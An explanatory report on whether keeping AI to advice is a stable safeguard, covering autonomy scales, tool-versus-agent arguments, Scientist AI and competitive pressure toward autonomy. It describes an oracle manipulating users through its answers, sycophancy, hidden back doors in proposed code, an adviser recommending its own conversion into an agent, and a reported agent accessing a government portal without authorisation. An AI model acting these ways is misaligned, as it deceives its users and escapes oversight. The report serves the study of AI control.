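# Full autonomy for AI systems in consequential tasks, and whether limiting AI to advice or research is a stable safeguard

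## What separates an AI that advises from an AI that acts

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can inform a human decision, or it can make the decision and carry it out. A program that marks a suspicious shadow on an X-ray informs a doctor's decision, while one that buys and sells shares without asking anyone makes the decisions a trader would have made and acts on them. In recent years developers have connected language models, the systems behind chatbots, to browsers, databases and payment systems, so models that used to answer questions can now also take actions. This matters most for consequential tasks, where an error can cause serious or irreversible harm to people, property, rights or security. A common proposal for such tasks is to let AI advise or do research and leave the actions to people.

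People disagree about whether that proposal would last, partly because they use "tool", "agent" and "autonomous" to mean different things. It helps to define these terms using a single case.

### One payments system, four arrangements

A company that receives a few hundred invoices a week might use an AI system to help process them. At first the system only reads the invoices and flags the odd ones, such as a duplicate or an invoice from a supplier whose bank details have changed. A clerk reads the flags, logs in to the bank and makes the payments. This is *advisory AI*, or tool AI, which gives answers, predictions or recommendations and leaves every action to a person. The extreme case, still hypothetical, is an *oracle*, a very capable AI that can only answer questions.

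Next the company lets the system fill in the transfers, and each one waits in a queue until the clerk approves it. The system is now an *AI agent*, meaning it takes actions through software or machinery to pursue a goal. But it works under *per-action approval*, meaning a person must approve each action before the AI takes it. People often call this a "human in the loop".

When the queue gets long, the company lets the system pay known suppliers by itself up to a limit, while the clerk watches a running list and can step in. This is called *supervised autonomy*, or "human on the loop". Finally, the company removes the limit and gives the clerk other work. Under *full autonomy*, the AI chooses and carries out actions, and no one is expected to approve or watch them.

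Suppose a fraudster poses as a real supplier and asks for payment into a new account, and the AI misses the fraud. If the AI only advises, the clerk still has to type in the unfamiliar account number, and she may question it. Under per-action approval, the AI has already prepared the transfer and she only has to click a button to approve it. Under supervised autonomy, the money leaves before she looks, and she can only try to recall it within the time the bank allows. Under full autonomy, the company finds out when the real supplier complains. The AI makes the same mistake in each case, but the cases differ in how much human work stands between the mistake and the loss, and in whether that work happens before or after the money moves.

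Requiring a clerk to approve a transfer doesn't make the money any easier to recover, though. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which depends on the design of the approval process, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. A company could reasonably let an AI sort invoices into folders unsupervised and still require a person to approve every large transfer.

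The underlying model can also be identical in all four arrangements. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats what an agent may do as its own scale, set by how much accountability an organisation is willing to take on. It follows that a more capable model doesn't have to get more freedom. (Whether people will in fact withhold the freedom is a different matter, and most of the argument is about that.)

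Graded scales like these are old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank, who defined ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. The same level number can mean different things on different scales. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), level two means acting only after human approval. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, level two means only making suggestions, which ranks one level above carrying out a bounded task on command.

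The meaning of "full autonomy" also varies. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale on which it means the ability to perform all tasks without oversight or control, and reports that no such agents are in operation yet. This report uses the term more narrowly, to describe an arrangement for a particular task. A company can create such an arrangement in an afternoon by deleting a spending limit.

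### Displaying the best action, or executing it

The best-known statement of the difference between advising and acting comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI, and he complained that it had neglected an obvious option. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described both kinds of system as starting from the same calculation. Given a fixed set of data D and some quantity P to maximise, the program finds the action A that scores highest:

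A* = the action A for which P(A, given D) is greatest.

A tool then displays A*, along with its likely effects and the runners-up. An agent executes A*. Nothing else has to differ.

His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one; a user who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. He also mentioned Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It answered aloud on the show, in what he called agent mode, but it could as easily have listed its top candidates with a score beside each. In the payments case, A* is "pay this invoice on Thursday", and the difference between advising and acting is whether the system shows that instruction to the clerk or sends it to the bank.

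Karnofsky distinguished the tool he proposed from what the Institute called an oracle. He understood the Institute to mean either an agent with its own goals that people had confined to a box, or one whose builders had somehow made it want to answer helpfully. A tool, he held, wants nothing, so there is no reason to expect its output to be deceptive. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* did not accept the separate category and classed his proposal under "planning Oracles". The disagreement goes beyond labels to whether a powerful enough planner is safe merely because it stops at the plan.

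Karnofsky's argument depends on separating calculation from execution. He believed programmers could do this in nearly all modern software and thought, though without high confidence, that the same would hold for intelligence in general. If he was right, anyone can turn an agent into a tool by replacing one step. But turning a tool into an agent is just as easy. A system administrator, commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, said he does this all the time. He writes something that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. He called this "a natural progression". The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, later argued on economic and technical grounds that tool-only use is an "unstable equilibrium".

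(Some authors use "tool" for something else entirely. When Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls AI a tool, she means that it should stay under human control and serve human purposes, which a payments system acting within limits might well do.)

### Five roles for the user

Most products now fall somewhere between the two positions in Karnofsky's distinction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes this middle range by the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and distinguishes it from agency, which depends on what the agent is able to do. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, yet it can run all night unsupervised. Developers can also make an agent ask the user before every step, even if it has a great deal of agency through a browser, a command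 line and a bank login.

One thought experiment varies only an agent's autonomy. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and a user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

When the user is an *operator*, they plan the work and do most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request, or completes a line of code, and it waits for approval before taking any action it has proposed itself. When the user is a *collaborator*, the user and the agent plan the work together and divide it. For example, the agent might read reports while the user analyses the data. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.

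When the user is a *consultant*, the agent leads. It asks which literature to explore further and whether its references look sound. The user can comment, pause it or request changes, but may be unable to take over or edit the output directly. When the user is an *approver*, the agent contacts them only when it meets a problem it can't resolve alone, such as a missing password, or reaches an action that needs sign-off, including any the user listed beforehand. When the user is an *observer*, the agent doesn't contact them at all, and they can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

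The word "approver" misleadingly suggests that a person approves each action, but an agent at this level asks only about flagged actions. In the payments case, this is the stage at which the system pays within limits and refers large transfers to the clerk. Approving every action is closer to the operator's end of the scale. The observer's position is ambiguous too. An observer who reads the log and would press the switch provides crude supervision, but if the observer never opens the log, the system has full autonomy, even if the product is called something else.

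Feng and colleagues recommend the operator arrangement for high-stakes work that takes expertise, and the approver arrangement for tasks with many small decisions where an error does little harm. They think the risks of agents at the top of the scale, which the user can only observe, may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in closed environments or when the material is so complex that human intervention makes the result worse. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

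Feng and colleagues propose determining an agent's level of autonomy by running it on a set of tasks with no help, then adding user involvement step by step until it reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that reaches that rate alone gets the highest level. This fits a little awkwardly with their view that autonomy is a design decision, because the test partly measures what the agent can do without a person, while a company's rules cover what it is allowed to do.

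### Acting in order to advise

In Karnofsky's scheme, the data set D stays fixed while the program calculates. Some had objected that a tool might need to gather data. He answered that it could tell its users what to collect and why, and perhaps fetch more itself through a small set of safe, predetermined actions.

Research assistants built on language models act in order to produce their advice. The agent in Feng and colleagues' example delivers a written report, which is advice in the ordinary sense, but to produce it the agent opens websites, downloads data sets, asks the user for passwords, and writes and runs code on the user's computer. It chooses each action in light of the one before, and a person who reads only the finished report sees none of them. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public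 medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal, in a run of activity that OpenAI attributed to models that "attempted to look up answers".

Anyone who restricts an AI to advice has to specify which of its actions the restriction covers. If it covers only the final output, the assistant can do anything while preparing its answer. Requiring approval for every step, including each search and script, would make the assistant much less useful. Most real arrangements fall in between. For example, the assistant may read public web pages freely but run code only on an isolated machine.

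In *From Recommender to Actor*, Rashid (2026) looks for the point at which a model's output stops being information and becomes an intervention in the world. *When the Machine Starts to Act*, Rashid's informal account of the paper, gives the criteria as four questions: whether the system can change anything in the outside world, whether it chooses its own method, whether its effects would be hard to reverse, and whether anything of moral weight, such as someone's rights or money, is at stake. All four answers are yes for the payments system that pays freely, while at least the first is no for the one that flags invoices. The answers are mixed for a research assistant. It chooses its own method, but downloading a public table changes almost nothing, and anyone can delete the copy. The answers can also change halfway through a task, as when the same assistant reaches a login page and tries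 a password, so the questions are better suited to classifying actions than products.

### Two meanings of a research role

The phrase "limit AI to research" has a second ambiguity. It can mean that the AI helps answer people's research questions by finding and summarising papers, checking calculations and proposing hypotheses. Karnofsky had this meaning in mind when he suggested that a very capable tool could help people work out how to build safe agents.

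A research role can also mean that the AI does AI research. *AI R&D automation* is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, such as writing training code, running experiments and choosing which results to build on. This work produces a more capable AI system, and an error or hidden flaw in it could pass into that system, even though it can look like desk work from outside because it moves no money or machinery. Feng and colleagues note that safety frameworks at Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat the ability to do AI R&D autonomously as a risk threshold. Karnofsky's own post also includes this kind of research, since he thought people could plug a tool into a self-improvement process that would stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool. AI R&D is a consequential task by the definition above, and confining an AI to it isn't cautious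 just because it is called research.

### What a stable safeguard has to withstand

A restriction is a *stable safeguard* if people still keep it, and it still works, when breaking it would bring an advantage and when AI systems become more capable. These conditions matter because people will keep nearly any restriction when they have nothing to gain by breaking it. No sensible company would let the payments system pay invoices on its own if it misreads one in ten. The restriction is tested once the system misreads only one in ten thousand and the clerk is the slowest part of the process, because the company would then gain by lifting the restriction.

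The restriction can fail because people drop it. The company switches off the approval queue, or raises the limit until it no longer has any effect. They may have good reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them, and it recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability. Karnofsky, too, expected people to skip some reviews of data collection once experience had shown that those steps worked. But a track record covers only the situations the system has already met. If a failure appears only in more capable systems, or only when the sums get large, people who relax the rule in response to good behaviour will have done so before the failure occurs. Evidence on whether people drop restrictions comes from models of competition, from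 data on how users change their settings over time, and from the history of trading, driving and weapons. Laws and company commitments are attempts to prevent people from dropping them.

A restriction can also survive in form only, as when a clerk must still approve each transfer but clears three hundred before lunch without opening one. The usual explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, though even a sceptical clerk would do the same if the workload left ten seconds per transfer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, requires the person approving an action to see the evidence and the uncertainty, and to form a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. An operator who can't meet these conditions doesn't count as oversight under the framework. Few payment queues would meet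 this standard, since transfers are prepared so that the clerk doesn't have to work them out herself. Feng and colleagues make a related point about risk thresholds, which is that an agent that can earn money on its own after one click from a user is about as risky as one that doesn't need the click.

This heading also covers cases in which the AI itself gets around the rule, because the agent acts even though the company hasn't repealed it. Experiments on people who check AI output are relevant to the clerk's side of the problem, while tests of agents and reports of real incidents are relevant to the AI's side.

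In the remaining case, everyone keeps the restriction and checks the advice properly, but the advice still causes harm. *Tools versus agents*, an early response to Karnofsky, describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and offers two plans, one of which is to kill everybody. A reader would reject that plan at once. A plan is more worrying when the reader can't see the harm in it, because the plan is long and technical or because the summary leaves the harm out. In the payments case, the clerk studies every recommendation carefully, but everything she knows about a supplier comes from the AI. More diligence would fix an approval that existed in form only, but here she would also need another source of information. Theoretical arguments about tools and oracles address this failure most directly, and experiments on how people respond to wrong advice show it on a small scale.

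## Does keeping an AI to advice remove the danger? The theoretical arguments

The case for keeping an AI to advice starts from the belief that letting it act is dangerous. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue that the risk to people grows as users give up more control to a system. They want to rule out only the top step of a five-step scale, in which each step lets the model decide more inside a program.

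| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | In the payments case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything | The program prints the model's comment on an invoice |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | What happens on each path | The model sorts invoices into "routine" and "suspicious" |
| Tool call | How a function runs | What functions the program runs | The model fills in the account and the amount for a transfer |
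| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how, and whether to go on | Which functions exist | The model works through the month's invoices |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing | The model writes itself a connection to a second bank |

The scale does not measure whether a person approves each action. A payments system with fixed functions that pays every invoice without supervision counts only as a multi-step agent, while an agent that writes its own scripts is at the top level even if a programmer reads each script before it runs. Mitchell and colleagues reserve the top level for agents that write new code because, on the lower four levels, developers control which code an agent can reach and can block, for example, all contact with third parties. An agent that writes new code can cause a breach that nobody prepared for.

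To find out how risk changes along the scale, they collected claims about agents from companies, surveys and news stories, sorted them under fourteen values, and asked how more autonomy affects each. They think it could raise or lower the risk for assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability. For the other nine (accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness), they think the risk grows. For example, an error that would have been one wrong sentence in a chatbot's reply leads a tool-calling system to pick the wrong tool, and in a multi-step agent every later step builds on that error. An agent with access to its owner's bank account for shopping can also drain the account. Operations that are safe individually can be harmful in combination.

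The claim that risk rises with autonomy rests on reasoning about mechanisms, not on accident rates. One or two of the fourteen judgements also look shaky. The risk from humanlikeness is marked as rising with autonomy, but according to the explanation beside it, the simplest chatbot already has the problem.

People also make mistakes, and a system that makes fewer than the clerk might do better without her. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree: an agent has no moods and doesn't get tired, so it may treat customers more consistently. But they give the objection itself about a sentence, credited to remarks by the film director Alex Garland, and answer that people should always keep some control. They also report "no clear benefit" from full autonomy, which seems at odds with their own finding that assistiveness increases at every level of autonomy.

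Suppose the payments system gets one invoice in 10,000 wrong, and the clerk catches half of those errors but also wrongly holds up one good payment in 1,000. Over 10,000 invoices, the system alone makes one error, while the system and the clerk together make about ten and a half. By that count, she makes things worse. But her ten errors are late payments, which cost perhaps £20 each, or £200 in all, while the errors she catches are frauds. Leaving her wages aside, she is worth having if a fraud costs more than £400. If she catches only one error in a hundred, a fraud has to cost more than £20,000. So whether to keep a human check depends on how bad the worst errors are and how many of them the person really catches. The system's lower error rate doesn't settle the question, and neither does a general statement that autonomy is risky.

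Mitchell and colleagues' best example is a case where the worst possible error would have been very bad. In 1980, computer systems falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered that the alarm was false by checking one warning system against another, which someone who knows only what the AI tells them cannot do.

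### What an adviser can still do

Suppose the company keeps its restriction and the clerk reads every recommendation properly. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of things a system can do to the world. They argue that a system needs all three to threaten human control, so removing any one removes most of that danger. An advice-only rule restricts affordances. Their example of a mind with no affordances at all is a person with locked-in syndrome, who can be very intelligent but can't act on anything. An oracle still has some affordances, because people read what it writes and act on it.

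Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg wrote in 2012 about how to control an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and Armstrong wrote about it again with Xavier O'Rorke in 2017. Bengio and colleagues cite the later paper for the point that even an oracle may count as an agent, because it acts on its surroundings through its users. Whether that is alarming depends on what determines its answers. If the system has any goal concerning the outside world, it can pursue that goal by choosing what to tell people. Even an innocent goal can lead to this. If developers reward an oracle over many years for forecasts that come true, one good way for it to score well is to make the world easier to forecast.

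A goal like this could arise from ordinary training. Developers commonly reward a chatbot for answers that human raters like, so the reward depends on the answer's effect on a person. This often leads to sycophancy, where the system tells users what they would like to hear. Sycophancy is much less serious than a scheming oracle, but in both cases the system chooses answers for their effect on people. An advice-only rule does not prevent this, because a system can flatter users through the advice it gives. How far people yield to a persuasive machine is a question for experiments.

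A plan can also do harm through what it leaves out, even without deception, because the planner ignores everything outside the quantity it maximises. In the discussion under Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents*, one commenter imagines a machine with two modules, each good for a different type of problem. Its owner asks for the cheapest solution to a type-A problem. The machine sells module B on eBay to reduce the total cost, and the owner finds out when a type-B problem turns up the next day. As a recommendation, that plan might read "£40 cheaper than the alternative". Karnofsky's tool would list the likely effects as well, but there are far too many to list, so somebody has to decide in advance which ones matter, which is the same problem as specifying the goal correctly.

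Advice is more dangerous when the reader can't check it. Bengio and colleagues worry about asking an untrustworthy AI how to build a safe superintelligence, a system generally smarter than people. The AI might propose code with a back door that its readers can't find, so they would approve every line and run it themselves.

Limiting an AI to advice does not protect against a user who means harm, because the rule leaves the action to that user. Such a user could ask for a bioweapon design, or for propaganda tailored to particular voters, and then carry out the answer personally. Bengio and colleagues also describe how a user can turn an adviser into an agent by asking what to do to achieve some goal, doing it, reporting what happened, and asking again. A short program can run that loop without the cooperation of whoever built the adviser.

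### The plan that puts the AI in charge

Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, argues that an AI adviser might recommend that people turn it into an agent. Somebody might ask a tool AI for the best plan for reaching a goal, using only resources that the person controls, such as money, energy and social influence. The AI is also one of those resources, and a very unusual one, because it is clever and fast and might be able to improve itself. So for almost any goal, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the smarter the AI is, the better that plan becomes.

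The plan could instead be long and complicated, with the conversion as a side effect. It could also set things up so that people constantly consult the AI and always follow its recommendations, which would have much the same result.

The argument needs a tool that searches over plans and scores them. Despite the title, the tool doesn't have to want anything. Armstrong calls the argument "somewhat weaker" than a related one he made earlier, and commenters raised objections. One held that a tool does nothing by default, so a tool told to do a finite task and stop will stop, just as Google Maps won't send you to Timbuktu if you ask the way to Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. Another commenter, told that a tool might find harmful ways to modify itself, asked for numbers and compared the worry to the fear that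 a particle collider would swallow the Earth. The reply was that nobody could give a specific example without a specific description of the system. A defender of the argument said that it certainly holds in a toy setup, and that the real question is how far it carries over to real systems.

The argument seems to apply only if the AI's possible plans include deploying the AI itself and the goal is open enough for deployment to help. A route planner doesn't meet the first condition because it can only propose routes. A language model asked how a company could reduce its late payments meets both. It could sensibly suggest letting the system pay invoices under £5,000 without waiting for the clerk, and a human consultant might suggest the same. (Gwern would add that agents reason better than tools, which strengthens the recommendation.) The advice may be honest and answer the question correctly,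 but if the company follows it because it is good, the AI will no longer be limited to advice.

### A forecast that causes what it predicts

Making a forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts, even though a forecast looks like the most harmless kind of advice because it recommends nothing. Bengio and colleagues call this *performative prediction*, a term they take from Perdomo and colleagues (2020).

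Suppose a bank's depositors read an AI's published estimate of the chance of a run on the bank this month. If the estimate is below 20%, they leave their money in, and the real chance of a run is 5%. If it is 20% or more, they rush to withdraw, and the real chance is 99%. Either 5% or 99% would therefore be an accurate forecast once people had read it, but if the AI publishes 99%, the bank will almost certainly fail.

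Which forecast does a reward for accuracy favour? A standard way to score a forecast is to take the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0, so that a lower score is better. The expected scores are

forecast 5%: 0.05 × (1 − 0.05)² + 0.95 × (0 − 0.05)² = 0.0475

forecast 99%: 0.99 × (1 − 0.99)² + 0.01 × (0 − 0.99)² = 0.0099

The forecast that ruins the bank scores nearly five times better, because a near-certain run is easier to predict than an uncertain month. A system whose developers reward it for accuracy after the fact would learn to publish the 99% forecast, without malice or false statements. Careful checking doesn't help much, because the usual check on a forecast is whether it came true, so a regulator who audits the system at the end of the year will find an excellent record.

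A warning can also prevent the run it predicts, if the central bank reads it and lends the bank enough cash. There may then be no estimate that stays accurate once it is published.

### Scientist AI

An AI adviser is useful only if people read its answers, so it can't be completely cut off from the world. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and his colleagues instead try to remove goal-directedness in a design called *Scientist AI*. If the system isn't trying to bring anything about, it matters less that its answers have effects. Bengio now works on the design at LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation.

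The design has two parts. A *world model* produces theories, which are causal explanations of the observed data written as statements in ordinary or formal language. It doesn't pick a winner. Each theory gets a weight in proportion to

(probability of the data if the theory is true) × (prior probability of the theory)

and the prior roughly halves for every extra bit that it takes to write the theory down, so short theories start with a large advantage. This is Bayesian inference with a preference for simplicity. An *inference machine* then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns a probability averaged over the theories:

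P(Y given X) = sum over all theories of: weight of the theory × P(Y given X and that theory)

where the weights add up to one.

The averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose a supplier sends the payments company new bank details. One theory, with weight 0.7, is that the supplier changed banks, which puts the chance of fraud at 1%. Another, with weight 0.3, is that somebody broke into the supplier's email, which puts it at 60%. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.60, or about 19%, which is high enough to stop the transfer. Ordinary training can leave a network relying on only one of several explanations that fit the data, and a network that relied on the innocent one would report 1%.

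Scientist AI would also distinguish what people write from what is true. Most of what an AI learns from is text, which shows that someone made a claim but doesn't establish that the claim is true. Today's language models learn to predict what people write. Scientist AI would instead treat "X is true" as one possible hidden cause of "someone wrote X", alongside others such as the writer's motives, and estimate the probability that X is true. Its answers therefore needn't reproduce the biases or drives of the people who wrote the text.

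Computing these sums exactly is impossible at any realistic scale, so a neural network would approximate them. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to converge on the one correct answer as computing power grows. This would make bigger systems safer, whereas current evidence suggests that they are less safe. They acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on small theories in particular domains and have yet to show how they scale.

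No goals should emerge, mainly because of how training works. The system adjusts its parameters to fit a fixed dataset, and the effects of its answers on the world never feed back as a reward. The oracle that made the world more predictable learned to do so from such a reward. Also, each well-posed question has only one correct probability, so the system can't choose among equally good answers for some other reason. (The design rejects questions with contradictory premises, because they have no defined answer and the system could give any.) The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it hard to pursue a plan over time. Finally, a theory that contained a hidden agenda would need extra bits to describe that agenda. Ten extra bits cut a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024, and Bengio and colleagues think an elaborate agenda would need many more than ten.

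### What LawZero added in 2026

The 2025 paper contains almost no mathematics, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a LawZero paper from July, turns part of the argument into a theorem. The central component, called the Predictor, must be trained under *consequence-invariance*, which means developers may never reward, rank or select versions of it by what happens in the world after people use it. Separate code, which people can read and audit, handles anything that looks like acting. That code includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted chance of harm too much compared with staying silent.

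The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway, by accident. At any stage of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If we group the Predictors that training could start from into bands by how well they fit the data, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band. C is the factor by which training might increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

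Those numbers are invented, but Bengio and colleagues argue that the real ones should be small. They reason that a Predictor can cause a catastrophe from behind a guardrail only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way over many questions, or by a very large margin. Hardly any random pattern of errors would do that, so R should be tiny. If no training signal depends on consequences, nothing in training favors such patterns, so C should stay modest. Both steps are plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish either, and its conclusion depends on both. The method for sorting raw text into facts and claims also exists only as a list of requirements.

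Bengio and colleagues give their guarantee a narrow scope. They exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile inputs from users, interactions between several Predictors, and any agent built on top of a Predictor. They also define "dangerous" by what a well-informed reader of the dataset would expect, so the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal.

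### Whether the design answers the objections

The reply to the concern about manipulation is strong in theory, because an adviser that was never rewarded or selected for its effect on people has no reason from training to steer them. But this condition is so strict that what most companies would call routine product testing can violate it. If a company tries two versions of a Predictor on its customers and keeps the one they return to, it has selected the Predictor by its consequences. Another problem is *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to report what it has internally worked out when that may differ from what it puts into words. LawZero's design makes the Predictor's forecasts depend on its explanations, so explanations that contribute nothing make the forecasts less accurate. Bengio and colleagues admit that this solves only part of the problem, since the network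 might hold information that it can't express as statements. They again rely on the theorem, replying that this hidden information could do real damage only by producing the coordinated errors that they argue are rare.

Unmentioned drawbacks are harder to catch. The guardrail checks for harm even if the user doesn't ask about it. It also tests a plan against several readings of a safety rule and can block the plan if it breaks any plausible one. This would probably catch the sale of module B, if some reading of the rules covered the owner's future needs. The guardrail can't catch a side effect that nobody thought to describe and that the data contain no evidence of.

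For forecasts that can change the outcome they predict, the 2025 paper suggests asking how likely a run would be if nobody ever saw the answer. For the bank above, the answer is 5%, which is harmless to publish. But suppose a weaker bank has a 25% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing that figure would raise the chance to 99%, because it is above the depositors' 20% threshold. The design therefore has a second copy of the system assess whether releasing the answer would do harm, and this answer stays secret. That works once, but if depositors know that the system usually publishes a figure for every bank, they will infer from a missing figure that the bank is at risk.

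In the 2026 paper, the surrounding code chooses among forecasts that would each come true, using criteria that people can inspect. This improves on leaving the choice to whatever the network learned. But an instruction to "only predict" doesn't specify which future the forecast should bring about, so somebody has to write that down. For the first bank, that choice decides whether the bank survives.

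Armstrong's argument doesn't apply in its original form to a system that returns probabilities, because such a system doesn't search for plans. But a manager can search for them by asking for the chance of hitting next year's target if people approve payments, and then the chance if the AI makes them directly. If the second chance is higher, an honest Predictor's answers will show it. Bengio and colleagues concede that asking the system for plans could bring back some of the risks of goal-seeking, even without a reward.

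Bengio and colleagues claim the least about misuse. The guardrail can block a question about explosives, but only while it is switched on, and they think bad actors might convert the system into an unguarded agent. They write that technical solutions alone can't deal with this, and call for law, regulation and treaties.

Bengio and colleagues also intend Scientist AI to work alongside some agents, not replace them everywhere. Besides helping human scientists, it would check the actions of AI agents and block those with too high a chance of harm. *AI Safety* (2026) discusses this use through the example of an agent that proposes a software patch, and adds independent verification and operational controls around the predictor. In the payments company, an agent would propose a transfer and the predictor might estimate a 0.3% chance of fraud. If the company had set its limit at 1%, the transfer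 would go through. The company could run this process all day without a clerk, even though the predictor only gives advice.

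## Why competition favours autonomy: arguments and models

A company that limits its AI to advice spends time and wages that a competitor can save by letting its AI act. Gwern gives two reasons why tools will lose to agents. The first is that agents are worth more to the people who deploy them, because those people want things done and human involvement tends to slow any process down. The second is that agents end up more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to compute and observe learns more than one that has to take the data it is given. The first reason would hold even if tools and agents were equally intelligent. If the second is also right, keeping an AI from acting makes its advice worse.

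### The slowest step

The economic argument is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step took. Suppose an AI takes 1 minute to prepare a payment and a clerk takes 9 minutes to review it. Even an AI that prepared payments instantly would cut the total only from 10 minutes to 9, making the process about 1.11 times as fast. Removing the review would cut the total to 1 minute, making the process ten times as fast.

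The relative gap widens as the AI gets faster. If a new model prepares the payment in 6 seconds, the process takes 9.1 minutes with the review and 0.1 minutes without it, or 91 times as long. The new model barely speeds up the process for the company that employs a clerk, because the review still takes 9 minutes, but it helps the company without one a great deal. Gwern concludes that a firm might replace people even with an AI that is worse than they are in many respects, if it is fast or cheap enough.

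How much the minutes matter depends on the task. In share trading, a short delay can cost the whole profit. But an invoice is often due in thirty days, so nobody minds a nine-minute wait, and a company with too many invoices can hire a second clerk. There the pressure comes from wages. Leaving her wages aside, the clerk who checked 10,000 invoices for the AI's one error was worth having if a fraud cost more than £400. At nine minutes an invoice she works 1,500 hours, which costs £30,000 at £20 an hour, and the break-even point rises to £60,400. If the AI improves to one error in 100,000, it rises to £604,000. A manager who did this sum honestly could drop the review without being careless. (The sum does assume that errors arrive one at a time. A fraudster who finds a weakness in the AI will send more than one invoice.)

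The company could also have the clerk review only some of the invoices. If she checks only the largest tenth, the average time falls from 10 minutes to 1.9, a fivefold speed-up, and those invoices may still account for most of the money. Gwern's arithmetic is a very strong argument against having a person approve every action, but a much weaker one against selective review.

Gwern adds that people who mostly watch a machine lose their skill and eventually introduce more errors than they remove, as he thinks happened in chess played by teams of people and programs. He accepts that law, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the change, but holds that the pressure "will always be there". That claim is hard to test, because a company that still employs a clerk today is not evidence against such pressure. He also cites a different view from Eric Drexler. *Reframing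 Superintelligence* (2019) grants the advantages of agency but argues that tools built for narrow domains will still win economically.

### Learning by choosing what to look at

The argument about intelligence is that an agent can always act as a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. Gwern says this holds only if the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. Getting that experience may be expensive if the agent has to learn by trying out bank transfers.

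The argument also draws on how learning works, since an AI that can choose its questions can learn from far fewer examples. Suppose a supplier's bills need a purchase order above some fixed amount between £1 and £1,000, and the AI has to find that amount. If it can only read old invoices, it needs two that happen to fall just either side of the threshold, and it may have to read around a thousand to find the amount to within about a pound. If it can ask, it asks about £500, then about £250 or £750 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range, so ten questions are enough. In general, to reduce the error to a small fraction ε, the passive learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, while the one that chooses its questions needs a number proportional to log(1/ε).

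On harder problems the passive learner may make no progress. Random movements of a robot arm almost never grip an object, so a record of them contains hardly any successes. A program can improve if it tries its best guess, observes the result and tries again. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned from human games to predict moves, then played against itself until it was better than any person. Gwern also thinks that a tool trained on human records can be dangerous because the records leave out the silliest mistakes, which experts avoid. The data therefore don't show what those mistakes lead to, and the tool may behave foolishly as soon as its work stops being routine.

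But Gwern uses "action" broadly. He includes a neural network choosing which part of its input to process, how long to keep computing, or which training example to study next, as well as the automated search for better network designs. None of these actions transfers money, so evidence that they make AI more intelligent isn't evidence that a company will gain by letting its AI pay suppliers.

The argument seems half right when compared with how developers train and use leading models in 2025 and 2026, and it is easy to tell which half is right.

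Developers still begin by training a model to predict already collected text, and that passive stage has produced far more general ability than Gwern's argument suggests. Since late 2024 they have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, often in mathematics or programming, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to correct attempts. When in use, models also search the web, run code and read the error messages. In both training and use, then, models learn or reason by acting, much as Gwern described.

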